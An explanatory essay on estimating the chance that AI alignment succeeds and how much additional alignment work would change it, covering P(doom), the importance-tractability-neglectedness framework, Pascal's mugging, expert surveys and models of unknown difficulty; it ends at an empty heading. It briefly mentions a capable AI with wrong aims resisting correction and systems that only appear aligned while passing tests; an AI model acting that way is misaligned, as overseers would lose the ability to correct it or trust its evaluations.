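# The probability that AI alignment succeeds and the value of additional alignment work

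## The chance of success and the effect of more work

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend. A very capable system with the wrong aims might resist correction and do irreversible damage. Researchers worry most about an existential catastrophe, which Benjamin Hilton, writing in 2022 for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described as human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". Some people try to prevent this through technical alignment work, which is research and engineering on the systems themselves. Others do governance work on the laws, company decisions and international agreements that shape how AI is built and used.

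People who discuss these risks often quote a single number, P(doom). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) defines it as a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which for some people means human extinction and for others includes the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anybody who offers such a figure is making a wild guess.

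*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of P(doom) are guesswork, because no past events resemble AI-caused extinction closely enough to supply a base rate and no theory exists from which to deduce the odds. But even someone who knew P(doom) exactly would not know how much another hundred researchers would change it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles. The forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping the company make the decision it faced.

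### Four quantities

Let p(E) be the probability of success, meaning no existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, given an amount of effort E, measured in people or dollars. Anyone using this notation has to say which kind of effort E counts, because a world with strict regulation and no technical research differs a good deal from one with extensive technical research and no regulation. In the table, E is the effort people are now expected to make, ΔE is additional effort, and the numbers are invented.

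| Quantity | Notation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Default success probability | p(0) | 50% if nobody works on the problem |
| Expected-effort success probability | p(E) | 70% with the 1,000 people now expected |
| Marginal effect | p(E + ΔE) − p(E) | 1 percentage point, if 100 more people raise 70% to 71% |
| Marginal effect per unit of resources | [p(E + ΔE) − p(E)] / ΔE | 0.01 percentage points per person, or 1 in 10,000 |

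The 1,000 people in the illustration raise the chance of success by 20 points, an average of 0.02 points each. Each of the next hundred adds half that. So even someone who knew both p(0) and p(E) could not read the marginal effect off them; it depends on the shape of p beyond the present level of effort. (What counts as zero effort is also less obvious than the notation suggests, since companies would do some of this work for commercial reasons.)

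P(doom) equals 1 − p(E) only if the speaker uses "doom" to mean alignment failure and assumes the expected amount of effort. Often neither condition holds. The catastrophes that Scribner describes include people using AI to build weapons, which an AI that does what its user wants would not prevent. On effort, a reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, pointed out that some optimistic forecasters must already be assuming that governments will curb the technology, in which case their low figures cannot be used to show that curbs are unnecessary.

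One survey did ask for probabilities at two levels of effort. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years, first under business as usual, with no additional AI-specific mitigations, and then assuming that organisations and governments make what MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts". The probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five with the mitigations.

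Unlike a bare P(doom), that comparison has the form of a marginal effect, but it is coarse. The count changes if a risk falls from 11% to 9% but not if it falls from 21% to 11%. For the risk the study calls dangerous capabilities, the panel's average was 21.5% under business as usual and still above 10% with mitigations, so the experts expected the mitigations to remove less than 11.5 percentage points. Calculating an effect per dollar would also require the cost of the mitigations. In the study, "catastrophic" meant harm such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

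### Two problems

A funder might have to choose which of two problems, A and B, to send a hundred people to work on, where the stakes are equal. The extra work would raise the chance of success from 90% to 90.1% for A and from 10% to 15% for B. The gain is fifty times as large for B, so B is the better choice even though work on it will probably still fail.

The work could have different effects even if the starting probabilities stay the same. Researchers on A might have a method that works but too few people to apply it, while nobody on B knows where to begin. The hundred people would then raise A from 90% to 96% and B from 10% to 10.1%, so A would gain sixty times as much as B.

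The existing chance of success limits how much extra work can add. Extra work can add at most ten percentage points to A, which starts at 90%, and at most ninety to B, which starts at 10%. This limit matters a great deal when the chance is already 99.99%, but rather little at 70%, where the gain could still be large or negligible.

Extra work on a problem achieves something only in the cases where success would not have come without it. People overlook this when they argue that alignment is likely to succeed and is therefore a good bet for more work, or that it is likely to fail and is therefore not worth trying. In the first version of problem B, 85 attempts in 100 fail despite the extra work, but the work still produces five additional successes. A low p(E) may describe a problem that no amount of work would solve or one that hardly anyone has worked on, so two problems with the same p(E)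 can call for opposite decisions.

With equal stakes, the expected gain from reducing P(doom) depends on how many percentage points the reduction removes. Cutting P(doom) from 10% to 1% is therefore worth the same as cutting it from 99% to 90%, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. The first cut raises that chance from 90% to 99%, a factor of only 1.1, while the second raises it from 1% to 10%, a factor of ten. In the discussion under *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, one participant agreed that the useful question is how far P(doom) can be changed, but mistakenly claimed that either cut would multiply the expected value of the future by ten.

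The post makes the stronger claim that priorities would be almost the same whether P(doom) was 1% or 99%. A commenter who works on prioritisation objected that a credible figure would be worth billions of dollars, because companies and governments need one to decide how much accident risk to run, how long to delay a system for testing, and whether to race at all. This is a good objection about whether and when to build the technology, where the total risk matters directly, but choosing where to put another year of safety work is a different decision.

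### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare causes for a living have a standard way of estimating what an addition achieves. Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a charity-research project, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The best-known presentation is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in 2016 and which uses the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The three factors are ratios:

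- Importance (scale) = good done / percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability (solvability) = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. If that good is a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe, the product is how much each extra person or dollar raises that chance.

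80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying ratios. For example, a problem might score 16 because solving it fully would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 6 because 1,000 people work on it full time, and 6 because doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it. One more person would increase the workforce by 0.1% and solve a tenth of that, or 0.01%, of the problem. This would cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, or one chance in 100,000. The scores add up to 28, for which 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same answer. 80,000 Hours warns that such figures are extremely approximate and are more useful for comparing problems than for measuring any one of them.

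In the framework, tractability is how much more of a problem is solved when resources grow by a given proportion. In everyday English, a tractable problem is one that people will probably solve. The two meanings may be confused because the framework's measure can also involve a probability. For example, 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. That 10% is the chance that the added effort solves the problem, not the chance that somebody eventually solves it.

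The notation makes the difference plain. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the *remaining* problem a doubling of direct effort would solve. For an all-or-nothing problem with success probability p(E), the part that remains is the chance of failure, 1 − p(E), so

tractability = [p(2E) − p(E)] / [1 − p(E)].

If the hundred people in the first version of the example doubled the effort, the tractability of problem A would be 0.1/10, or 1%, and that of problem B would be 5/90, or about 5.6%. On the same definition, importance is the value of success multiplied by 1 − p(E). Multiplying importance by tractability cancels 1 − p(E) and leaves the value of success times the gain, p(2E) − p(E). A high P(doom) therefore makes a problem more important but not more tractable.

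Hilton's 2022 profile of AI risk assessed tractability separately from the size of the risk. It put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe within a century at around 10% and counted some 300 people working directly on the problem. It rated the problem "moderately tractable", noting that assessments of tractability "vary enormously". Tractability is usually the hardest of the three factors to score, as 80,000 Hours concedes, because it requires a forecast, while neglectedness requires only a count.

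The framework can also mislead when people apply it to an approach instead of a problem. *ITN 201*, a guide to the framework's pitfalls, uses technical alignment research as an example, arguing that no amount of investment in it could reduce the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable to about zero. An estimate will be too high if it credits alignment research with the value of removing the entire risk and then assumes that each doubling of researchers removes a sizable share of that risk.

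### Pascal's mugging

An old debate over whether AI safety work is a "Pascal's mugging" also confuses the level of a probability with the amount that additional work would change it. In the thought experiment of that name, a stranger demands someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large benefit in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but a person who simply multiplies value by probability will hand over the wallet if the promised benefit is large enough. Critics say that people who give their careers to AI safety are making the same mistake. Defenders often reply that P(doom) is far too high for the comparison to hold.

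In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Effective Altruism Forum, April 24, 2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that both sides are wrong. He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passerby's wallet. The chance that the stranger can do this is one in a "bajillion", but the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. The passerby objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the probability of hell is 50%.

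Nobody would hand over their wallet because of that answer. The baseline risk is 50%, but handing over the wallet changes it by only half of one in a bajillion (half, because the coin might have landed heads anyway). Thornley concludes that a case is a Pascal's mugging when the probability of making a difference is tiny, whatever the baseline risk, so a defender of AI safety work has to argue that the work has a high enough probability of *averting* doom.

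He believes that it is because, he writes, the situation is unsettled and almost any reader is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This part of the post is weakly supported. Being four acquaintances away from a president is little evidence of how much influence a reader has, and a person's odds could be many orders of magnitude better than one in a bajillion and still be only one in a trillion. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* gives a more useful threshold. It observes that people routinely insure against or prevent risks of one in a million, and suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging should not arise at those odds or better.

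In replies to the LessWrong copy of the post, one commenter said that people who cite a high P(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and take for granted that large collective efforts could reduce the risk. Thornley agreed, and said the argument relies on a hidden premise that if doom is likely, the actor in question can probably avert it. He thought this premise was safe enough to leave unstated for the world or a government, but much too doubtful for an individual. Another commenter argued that tiny effects stop looking Pascalian once enough of them add up. If 10,000 people each cut the risk by one in a million, together they cut it by one percentage point, and the commenter thought it would be odd to call the joint project worthwhile but dismiss each contribution as Pascalian. This calculation assumes that each additional person reduces the risk by as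 much as the first.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the stranger with the wallet in the coin story either tips the coin towards heads or does nothing, whereas someone who goes into AI safety may also make catastrophe more likely. Many people in the field already believe that some of its respected projects do this, though they disagree about which ones. The marginal effect of a person's work is therefore the chance that it averts a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Someone with a three-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one lowers the risk by one in a million. Someone with those odds reversed raises it by the same amount.

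## What "by default" and "with current effort" refer to

In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", as IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* reported. That is more specific than most versions of P(doom) because it includes an event and a deadline, but it doesn't specify how much people do about the risk in the meantime. If Hinton was assuming that warnings like his persuade companies and governments to change course, the 10% is only the risk that remains after they do.

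People use phrases such as "by default" and "with current effort" for quite different conditions, and "success" for quite different outcomes. Both ambiguities affected a well-known estimate that the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave in 2019. He later answered detailed questions about it, so what he meant is unusually clear.

### Rohin Shah's 90%

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Asya Bergal asked Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, for his credence that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He said 80% to 90%, then settled on 90%, though he said this felt much too confident. He considered himself an optimist by the standards of alignment researchers.

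Later in the conversation, Shah explained that he had been imagining a world where the AI safety field vanishes but its past work survives, as do conscientious AI researchers who never took their ideas from that field. He thought those researchers would notice failures and correct them. He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would have small failures before they could have fatal ones, and he thought developers would be careful because extinction would kill them too. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70% or more.

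So Shah's "default" includes a lot of safety work. It corresponds to p(0) only if E includes just the work of the AI safety field. A default with no safety work at all, in which developers ignored every fault they found, would be much worse, and he gave no figure for it.

The 90% figure then circulated in several forms, some of which refer to longtermists, people who give great moral weight to how present actions affect the distant future.

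| Where the 90% appears | Work that stops | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question | Additional intervention "by us", such as safety research | Things go well |
| Shah's explanation later in the interview | All further work by the AI safety field | "We're still fine" |
| The published summary | Additional intervention by current longtermists | AI does not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans" |
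| A shorter version that others repeated | Additional intervention, by nobody in particular | AI systems are safe |

Wei Dai, who had been collecting estimates of AI risk, objected that these could not all be 90%. If there is a 90% chance that AI does not drive humans extinct by pursuing its own goals, and also a 90% chance that everything goes well, no probability is left for any other kind of disaster. Shah replied that the summary had the best wording. He had been considering only what he called adversarial optimization, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what humans want. The transcript has a note about this restriction, but readers who saw only the number would not have known about it.

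Dai then asked about disasters short of extinction, such as AI corrupting human values or freezing them in place. Shah said he was confused about what people's "actual" values are. Depending on the definition, he could imagine putting the chance of such an outcome above 90% or near zero. He also said that at another time of day, or with slightly different wording, he might have answered 80% or 95% to the original question. The corresponding chances of failure, 20% and 5%, differ by a factor of four.

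### Different meanings of success

"Alignment succeeds" can mean that researchers solve the technical problem, that they solve it before anyone builds a dangerous system, or that they solve it in time and developers use the solution. It can also mean that misaligned AI does not cause extinction, whether or not anyone solved the technical problem. Some people use a stricter definition that requires a good future overall, which AI could still prevent by helping a dictator or starting a war.

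Suppose there is a 70% chance that researchers find a method that works in time, an 80% chance that the relevant developers then adopt it, and a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe if either step fails. The chance that both steps succeed is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is that 56% plus half of the remaining 44%, or 78%. Three people who agreed on all of this could publish 70%, 56% and 78% as the chance that alignment succeeds, if the first meant finding a method in time, the second meant finding it and having it adopted, and the third meant avoiding catastrophe.

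The estimated effect of more work also depends on how success is defined. If extra research raised the chance of a timely solution from 70% to 72%, it would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 0.8 × 0.5), because developers might not use the solution and might have avoided catastrophe without it. Persuading developers to use a solution, so that the chance of adoption rose from 80% to 82%, would add 0.7 points. That gain would not be counted if success were defined as solving the technical problem.

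### One in ten, one in twenty, one in a thousand

Shah's estimate of a 90% chance of success implies a 1 in 10 risk if longtermists do nothing. In an online exchange about the interview, he also gave estimates for other amounts of action by longtermists. He was comparing his views with those in *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, and the researcher Michael Aird asked him what he was assuming. All these figures cover only the risk from misaligned AI.

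| Action by longtermists | Shah's risk | Compared with the action he expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 (10%) | 5 points higher |
| What he expected | 1 in 20 (5%) | |
| Surprisingly much | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 (4% or 3.3%) | 1 or 1.7 points lower |
| Very successful action | 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 4.9 points lower |

The action Shah expected would reduce the risk by five percentage points. Much more action would reduce it by another 1 to 1.7 points, at most about a third as much. Someone who took his 1 in 10 figure as the benefit of a large further push would have overestimated that benefit by a factor of six to ten.

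Unlike the other rows, the last row depends on the action being very successful, which people can work towards but can't choose. Quoting its 1 in 1,000 as what more effort would achieve therefore assumes that the effort works. If much more action either succeeded completely or changed nothing, Shah's figures would imply a 20% to 35% chance of success (1 or 1.7 points out of 4.9).

Aird was surprised that the second step was so small and suggested two explanations. Returns might already be diminishing steeply, or Shah might expect the field to grow so much that later workers would use up the easy opportunities before any unexpected extra effort began. Shah said the second explanation was closer. He added that longtermists are only one of many groups that push for caution, so a large increase in their work would probably not bring a similar increase in everyone else's. For example, if longtermists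 did a quarter of all the relevant work, doubling their effort would raise the total by only 25%. He also expected diminishing returns to research.

Shah later thought that he should perhaps revise the figures upwards, because he was pessimistic about worlds in which AI capabilities jump suddenly. The risk would rise by about five points, to roughly 15%, with no action from longtermists, and by about four points, to roughly 9%, with the action he expected. That action would then reduce the risk by six points instead of five, but by a smaller share, 40% instead of half, because it would remove only about one of the five added points.

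This arithmetic is only as reliable as its inputs. Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up, even more so than the 1 in 10", and he had reached it by supposing, for comparison with Ord, that longtermists could halve the risk. So the five-point benefit was close to an assumption. If his original answer had been 95% or 80%, halving the risk would have given a benefit of 2.5 or 10 points. Still, the exchange provides one person's estimates for the same event at several levels of effort, which are much rarer than estimates of the risk alone.

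### Subtracting one person's estimate from another's

Ord's headline figure for AI in *The Precipice* is also 1 in 10, but it measures the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, allowing for the chance that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) by then. If AGI arrives this century, his figure is 1 in 5. He wrote that his estimates "incorporate the possibility that we get our act together" and take the risks very seriously. According to Shah, Ord prefers not to condition on any particular response because it is usually unclear what the condition would mean, although in conversation he liked the phrase "without action from longtermists".

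Shah's 1 in 10 assumes that longtermists do nothing, and Ord's 1 in 5 assumes that humanity responds about as well as Ord expects. Setting one beside the other makes Ord look twice as pessimistic. Shah pointed out that the fair comparison is with his own 1 in 20, which makes Ord four times as pessimistic. (Even this is only approximate. Shah's figure is not limited to worlds that build AGI this century, though he thought that this condition would raise it only very slightly.)

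It may be tempting to combine such figures to find out what the work achieves, by taking a risk without action from one person and a risk with action from another. With Shah's 10% and Ord's 20%, the result is that action by longtermists *adds* ten points of risk, which neither of them believes. Writing r for the risk, the subtraction is really

r_Shah(no action) − r_Ord(expected response) = [r_Shah(no action) − r_Shah(expected action)] + [r_Shah(expected action) − r_Ord(expected response)],

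or 10 − 20 = (10 − 5) + (5 − 20). The first bracket is the effect of the work in Shah's view, which is five points. The second is the disagreement between the two men, which is minus 15 points and has nothing to do with what the work achieves. Here the mistake is obvious because the answer comes out negative. With two other people it could have come out at a plausible three or four points, and nobody would have noticed.

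It is hard to tell from the numbers even how much people disagree. Shah said that he and the philosopher William MacAskill appeared to differ a great deal, but that when they talked, they agreed on most things except how to combine the considerations into a probability. He expected to agree more with MacAskill than with a randomly chosen AI safety researcher who also said 90%.

### A baseline that moves

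In 2019 it was fairly easy to imagine the world without action from longtermists, because much of the field depended on them. AI companies now employ large alignment teams, so anyone who repeats the thought experiment has to decide whether those teams would disappear too. Some of their members may be longtermists, but the companies would still have commercial reasons to do the work and would probably hire other people.

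This can change the estimates without anyone changing their mind about how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk with all the expected work is still 5%, but companies would now do enough on their own to lower the risk without longtermists from 10% to 7%. Longtermists' contribution would fall from five points to two. Anyone who still quoted Shah's five-point difference would be crediting longtermists with work that companies would do without them. The difference could also grow if companies put most of their money into making AI more capable and the risk without outside pressure rose.

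"Current effort" is also ambiguous. It can mean the work done so far, today's researchers staying in their jobs, or the growing field that people expect. Shah's 1 in 20 is based on the last of these, as his answer to Aird shows, so it would be a mistake to call it the risk "with current effort". If a field has 1,000 people today and everyone expects it to have 3,000 by the time dangerous systems arrive, then p(E) already includes the 2,000 who have yet to join. Someone who joins next year adds to the 3,000 only if the field would have reached that size without her. If she takes a place that another person would have filled, she may add very little.

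### Surveys that ask about the work

Most surveys ask for the probability of a bad outcome and leave respondents to decide how much safety work to assume. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to separate that probability from the assumption by sending two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute or the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

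Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first was about this happening "as a result of humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second was about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%.

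Bensinger's research question is unusual because it asks respondents to compare the actual future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before AGI. If H is that effort, success means avoiding a drastic loss of value, and more research never turns a good outcome into a bad one, then the answer is p(H) − p(E). The median respondent therefore thought that this much additional research would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points.

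That is a marginal effect, but for a ΔE far larger than any funder could buy. Ten thousand people working for 200 years make two million researcher-years. Spread evenly, 20 percentage points would come to one in ten million per researcher-year, though the first few thousand researcher-years would presumably achieve far more than the last few thousand.

The respondents' comments show how much depended on the event and the kind of effort they had in mind:

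- One answered 15% for too little research and 30% for AI systems not doing as intended. This person assumed that the researchers would hand over a blueprint, which the people building AGI might ignore. If the researchers built the system themselves, the first answer would rise to about 30%.
- Another gave 20% and 90%, on the view that technical research is necessary but that success requires major efforts on many other things too.
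- A third gave 10% and 5%, because a truly massive research programme might also fix failures of coordination that have nothing to do with misaligned AI.

The second person thinks disaster is far more likely than the third does, but expects the massive research effort to reduce its probability by only ten percentage points more.

Comparing survey results across groups can be misleading, as a similar survey shows. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, ac and jonasschuett contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses. The median probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. One of the organisers noted that these figures ought to have been higher than Bensinger's, since they covered every kind of catastrophe from AI, but they were lower. No single person can consistently think a broad category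 less likely than one part of it, so the gap must come from differences in who replied, when they replied, or what they counted as a catastrophe, and it does not measure the importance of technical research.

AI Impacts runs a much larger series of surveys of AI researchers in general, rather than people who chose to work on safety. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers from the 2023 round, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, about 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Respondents in 2024 gave a median chance of 10% that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power,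 up from 5% the year before, and a mean of 18.3%.

The doubled median doesn't show whether safety work had become more useful. Researchers may have come to think that the technology is more dangerous or that people will do less to control it, and different people may have replied. The series also has separate questions about how important the alignment problem is, how hard it is and how valuable it is to work on now. The last of these comes closest to measuring a marginal effect. A researcher could, without contradiction, think the problem is important and very hard but see little value in working on it now, for instance because nobody has yet built the systems that will need aligning.

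The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did specify two levels of effort, and its panellists commented on the risk that AI pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. According to an AI-generated summary of their comments, many doubted the "pragmatic" mitigations. One expert thought these measures would reduce the risk "by a relatively small amount", and another wrote that there was "no unified theory" of how such goals emerge or how to prevent them.

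## How added effort changes the probability of success

Nobody knows how much work alignment requires. It might take a few thousand researcher-years (one researcher-year is one person working for a year), a few million, or more than people could do in time. The probabilities someone assigns to these amounts form a difficulty distribution, which determines both the chance of success and the effect of more work.

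Let D be the effort that alignment turns out to require, and E the effort that people make before dangerous systems arrive. They succeed if D is no larger than E, so

p(E) = P(D ≤ E).

Extra work makes the difference only if the expected effort would have fallen short and the addition closes the gap:

p(E + ΔE) − p(E) = P(E < D ≤ E + ΔE).

The chance of success is a cumulative probability, the total credence that alignment requires no more than E units of effort. A small addition of effort, ΔE, raises this chance by roughly ΔE times the density of the distribution at E, which measures how concentrated the credence is around that amount. The density is the slope of the cumulative probability, so it can't be reliably inferred from the chance of success alone.

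Two people can agree on the probability that alignment succeeds but disagree about how much additional work would raise it. Suppose people will put 100,000 researcher-years into alignment. One observer thinks there is a 70% chance that alignment needs fewer than 10,000 researcher-years and a 30% chance that it is impossible. He puts the probability of success at 70% and thinks doubling the effort wouldn't change that. Another observer is 70% confident that 100,000 researcher-years is enough and certain that 200,000 is. She also puts the probability of success at 70%, but thinks doubling the effort would raise it to 100%.

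### Problems of unknown difficulty

Most people's beliefs about alignment are vaguer than either of these. Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such cases in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He had in mind problems that people need to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but its cost is fairly easy to estimate.

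The model assumes that a problem stays completely unsolved until people have put in D units of effort, and that nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of that ignorance, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range, such as 10,000 to 100,000, should get more than a 30% chance of containing D. On a logarithmic scale, such a distribution has to be broad, and it is probably smooth, so he approximates it with a flat line. The line runs from x, the smallest effort that could plausibly be enough, to y, the largest that could plausibly be necessary. Between those limits,

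p(E) = ln(E/x) / ln(y/x).

Returns to effort are logarithmic, so doubling the effort adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success, whatever the starting level. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000 and takes a hundredth of the additional work. When total effort is E, one more unit adds 1/(E × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success. This gain halves each time E doubles.

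The gain also depends on how wide the plausible range is. In the table, people put in 100,000 researcher-years, and only the range differs.

| Plausible range, in researcher-years | Chance of success | Added by doubling the effort | Added by one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1 million | 50% | 15 points | 1 in 460,000 |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 50% | 7.5 points | 1 in 920,000 |
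| 10 to 1 billion | 50% | 3.8 points | 1 in 1.8 million |

The top row fails Cotton-Barratt's test of ignorance because each tenfold range gets a 50% chance, while the other two rows pass. All three people would give the same answer in a survey about P(doom), but the first expects four times as much benefit from extra work as the third.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses the same model to criticise an argument that people sometimes make for joining a cause. The argument is that the world is not on track to solve some enormous problem but one focused push would solve it, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on the push. This treats the difficulty as known. If alignment needed exactly 150,000 researcher-years, raising the total from 100,000 to 200,000 would raise the chance of success from 0% to 100%. Under the distribution in the middle row, the same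 increase adds 7.5 percentage points. finm recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that your work probably won't make the difference but doing it because the small chance that it will is worth the effort.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a single best guess can also make work look less valuable than it is. Someone convinced that alignment needs exactly 300,000 researcher-years would see no point in going from 100,000 to 200,000, because they would be ignoring the possibility that it needs fewer. He also noted that extra work on many problems leads to an earlier solution but doesn't affect whether one is eventually found. Alignment is different if the solution has to come before a particular technology, so E here includes only the effort people make before that technology arrives.

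The formula describes what someone should believe before any work starts. If people have put in z units of effort without success, and would have recognised a solution, they can rule out every requirement below z. The chance that the next unit is enough then becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). In the middle row of the table, researchers who had put in 100,000 researcher-years without success could give the next doubling a 15% chance of being enough, up from 7.5%. The 15% applies only if the first 100,000 researcher-years fail, which has a 50% chance, so it doesn't make the work more valuable in advance.

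The condition that researchers can recognise success is hard to meet in alignment. A system that has the intended aims and one that only appears to have them might both pass the available tests. Researchers who cannot tell the two apart could have a solution without knowing it, or could wrongly believe they have found one.

The model assumes that the task is possible, Cotton-Barratt said when a LessWrong reader asked how long to practise a Harry Potter levitation spell before it worked. For a task that may be impossible, he would multiply the result by the chance that it is possible. If that chance were 60% in the middle row, the chance of success with 100,000 researcher-years would drop from 50% to 30%, and doubling the effort would add 4.5 percentage points.

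These pieces come together in his follow-up post, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. There Cotton-Barratt writes tractability as

θ × q / ln(y/z),

where q is the chance of success by the time total effort reaches y, z is the effort so far, and θ adjusts for whether present efforts are anywhere near the range where success is plausible. Someone who gives a half chance of success by the time total effort is a thousand times today's gets 0.5/ln(1,000), or about 0.07. Someone more hopeful, who gives a two-thirds chance by a hundred times today's effort, gets about 0.14. These people disagree considerably about how hard the problem is, but their estimates of what a doubling would add are about 5 and 10 percentage points.

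It is hard to get a very low estimate just by widening the range. For a problem that is certainly solvable and lies within the range, the range would have to span 30 orders of magnitude for a doubling of effort to add only one percentage point to the probability of success. Anyone who believes that doubling alignment research would hardly matter is therefore relying on one of the other terms. The problem may be practically impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, which makes q very small. It may need far more effort than people could make soon, like sending people to other stars, which makes θ very small. Or, more optimistically, present efforts may already be past the range in which failure is plausible.

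### The logistic curve

Under the flat distribution, each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the probability of success right up to the ends of the range, and nothing beyond them. Many people who discuss alignment instead assume a logistic curve, in which the gains shrink gradually as success becomes very unlikely or very likely.

The curve is easiest to describe in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4, or 4:1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above. Suppose that log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effort:

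ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + k ln E.

The constant a reflects how difficult the problem is, and k how strongly the odds respond to effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the odds by 2 to the power k, so if k is 1, it doubles them. The derivative of the left-hand side with respect to p is 1/[p(1 − p)], so differentiating both sides with respect to ln E gives

dp/d(ln E) × 1/[p(1 − p)] = k,

and therefore

dp/d(ln E) = k·p(1 − p).

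This is the slope for a small proportional increase in effort. If k is 1, a 1% increase in effort raises the probability of success by about 0.25 percentage points when that probability is 50%, and by about 0.01 points when it is 1%.

| Chance of success | Slope, with k = 1 | Relative to the slope at 50% | Chance after the odds rise fivefold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1/250 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
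| 1% | 0.0099 | 1/25 | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 0.1275 | about 1/2 | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 83% | 33 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 1/25 | 99.8% | 0.8 |

The curve has the same slope at 1% and 99%, so a small amount of extra work adds equally little to the chance of success whether someone is very pessimistic or very optimistic. A large amount adds more when the chance starts at 1%. Multiplying the odds by five adds 3.8 percentage points there, because the curve gets steeper as the chance rises, but only 0.8 points at 99%, where the curve is flattening out. It would add the most, 38 points, if the chance started at about 31%. If k equals 1, multiplying the odds by five takes five times the effort.

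The 25-fold difference between 1% and 50% applies when the same *proportional* increase in effort is on offer. Dividing the slope by E gives the effect of one more unit:

dp/dE = k·p(1 − p)/E.

A problem with a 1% chance of success and 40 people working on it gains about as much from one more person as a problem with a 50% chance and 1,000 people, if k is the same for both. So the logistic curve does not imply that people should always avoid near-hopeless problems, because these may also be neglected. But an optimist and a pessimist about alignment are considering the same number of people working on the same problem. If they agree about k, neglectedness cannot make up for the difference in slope.

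### The merchant drones

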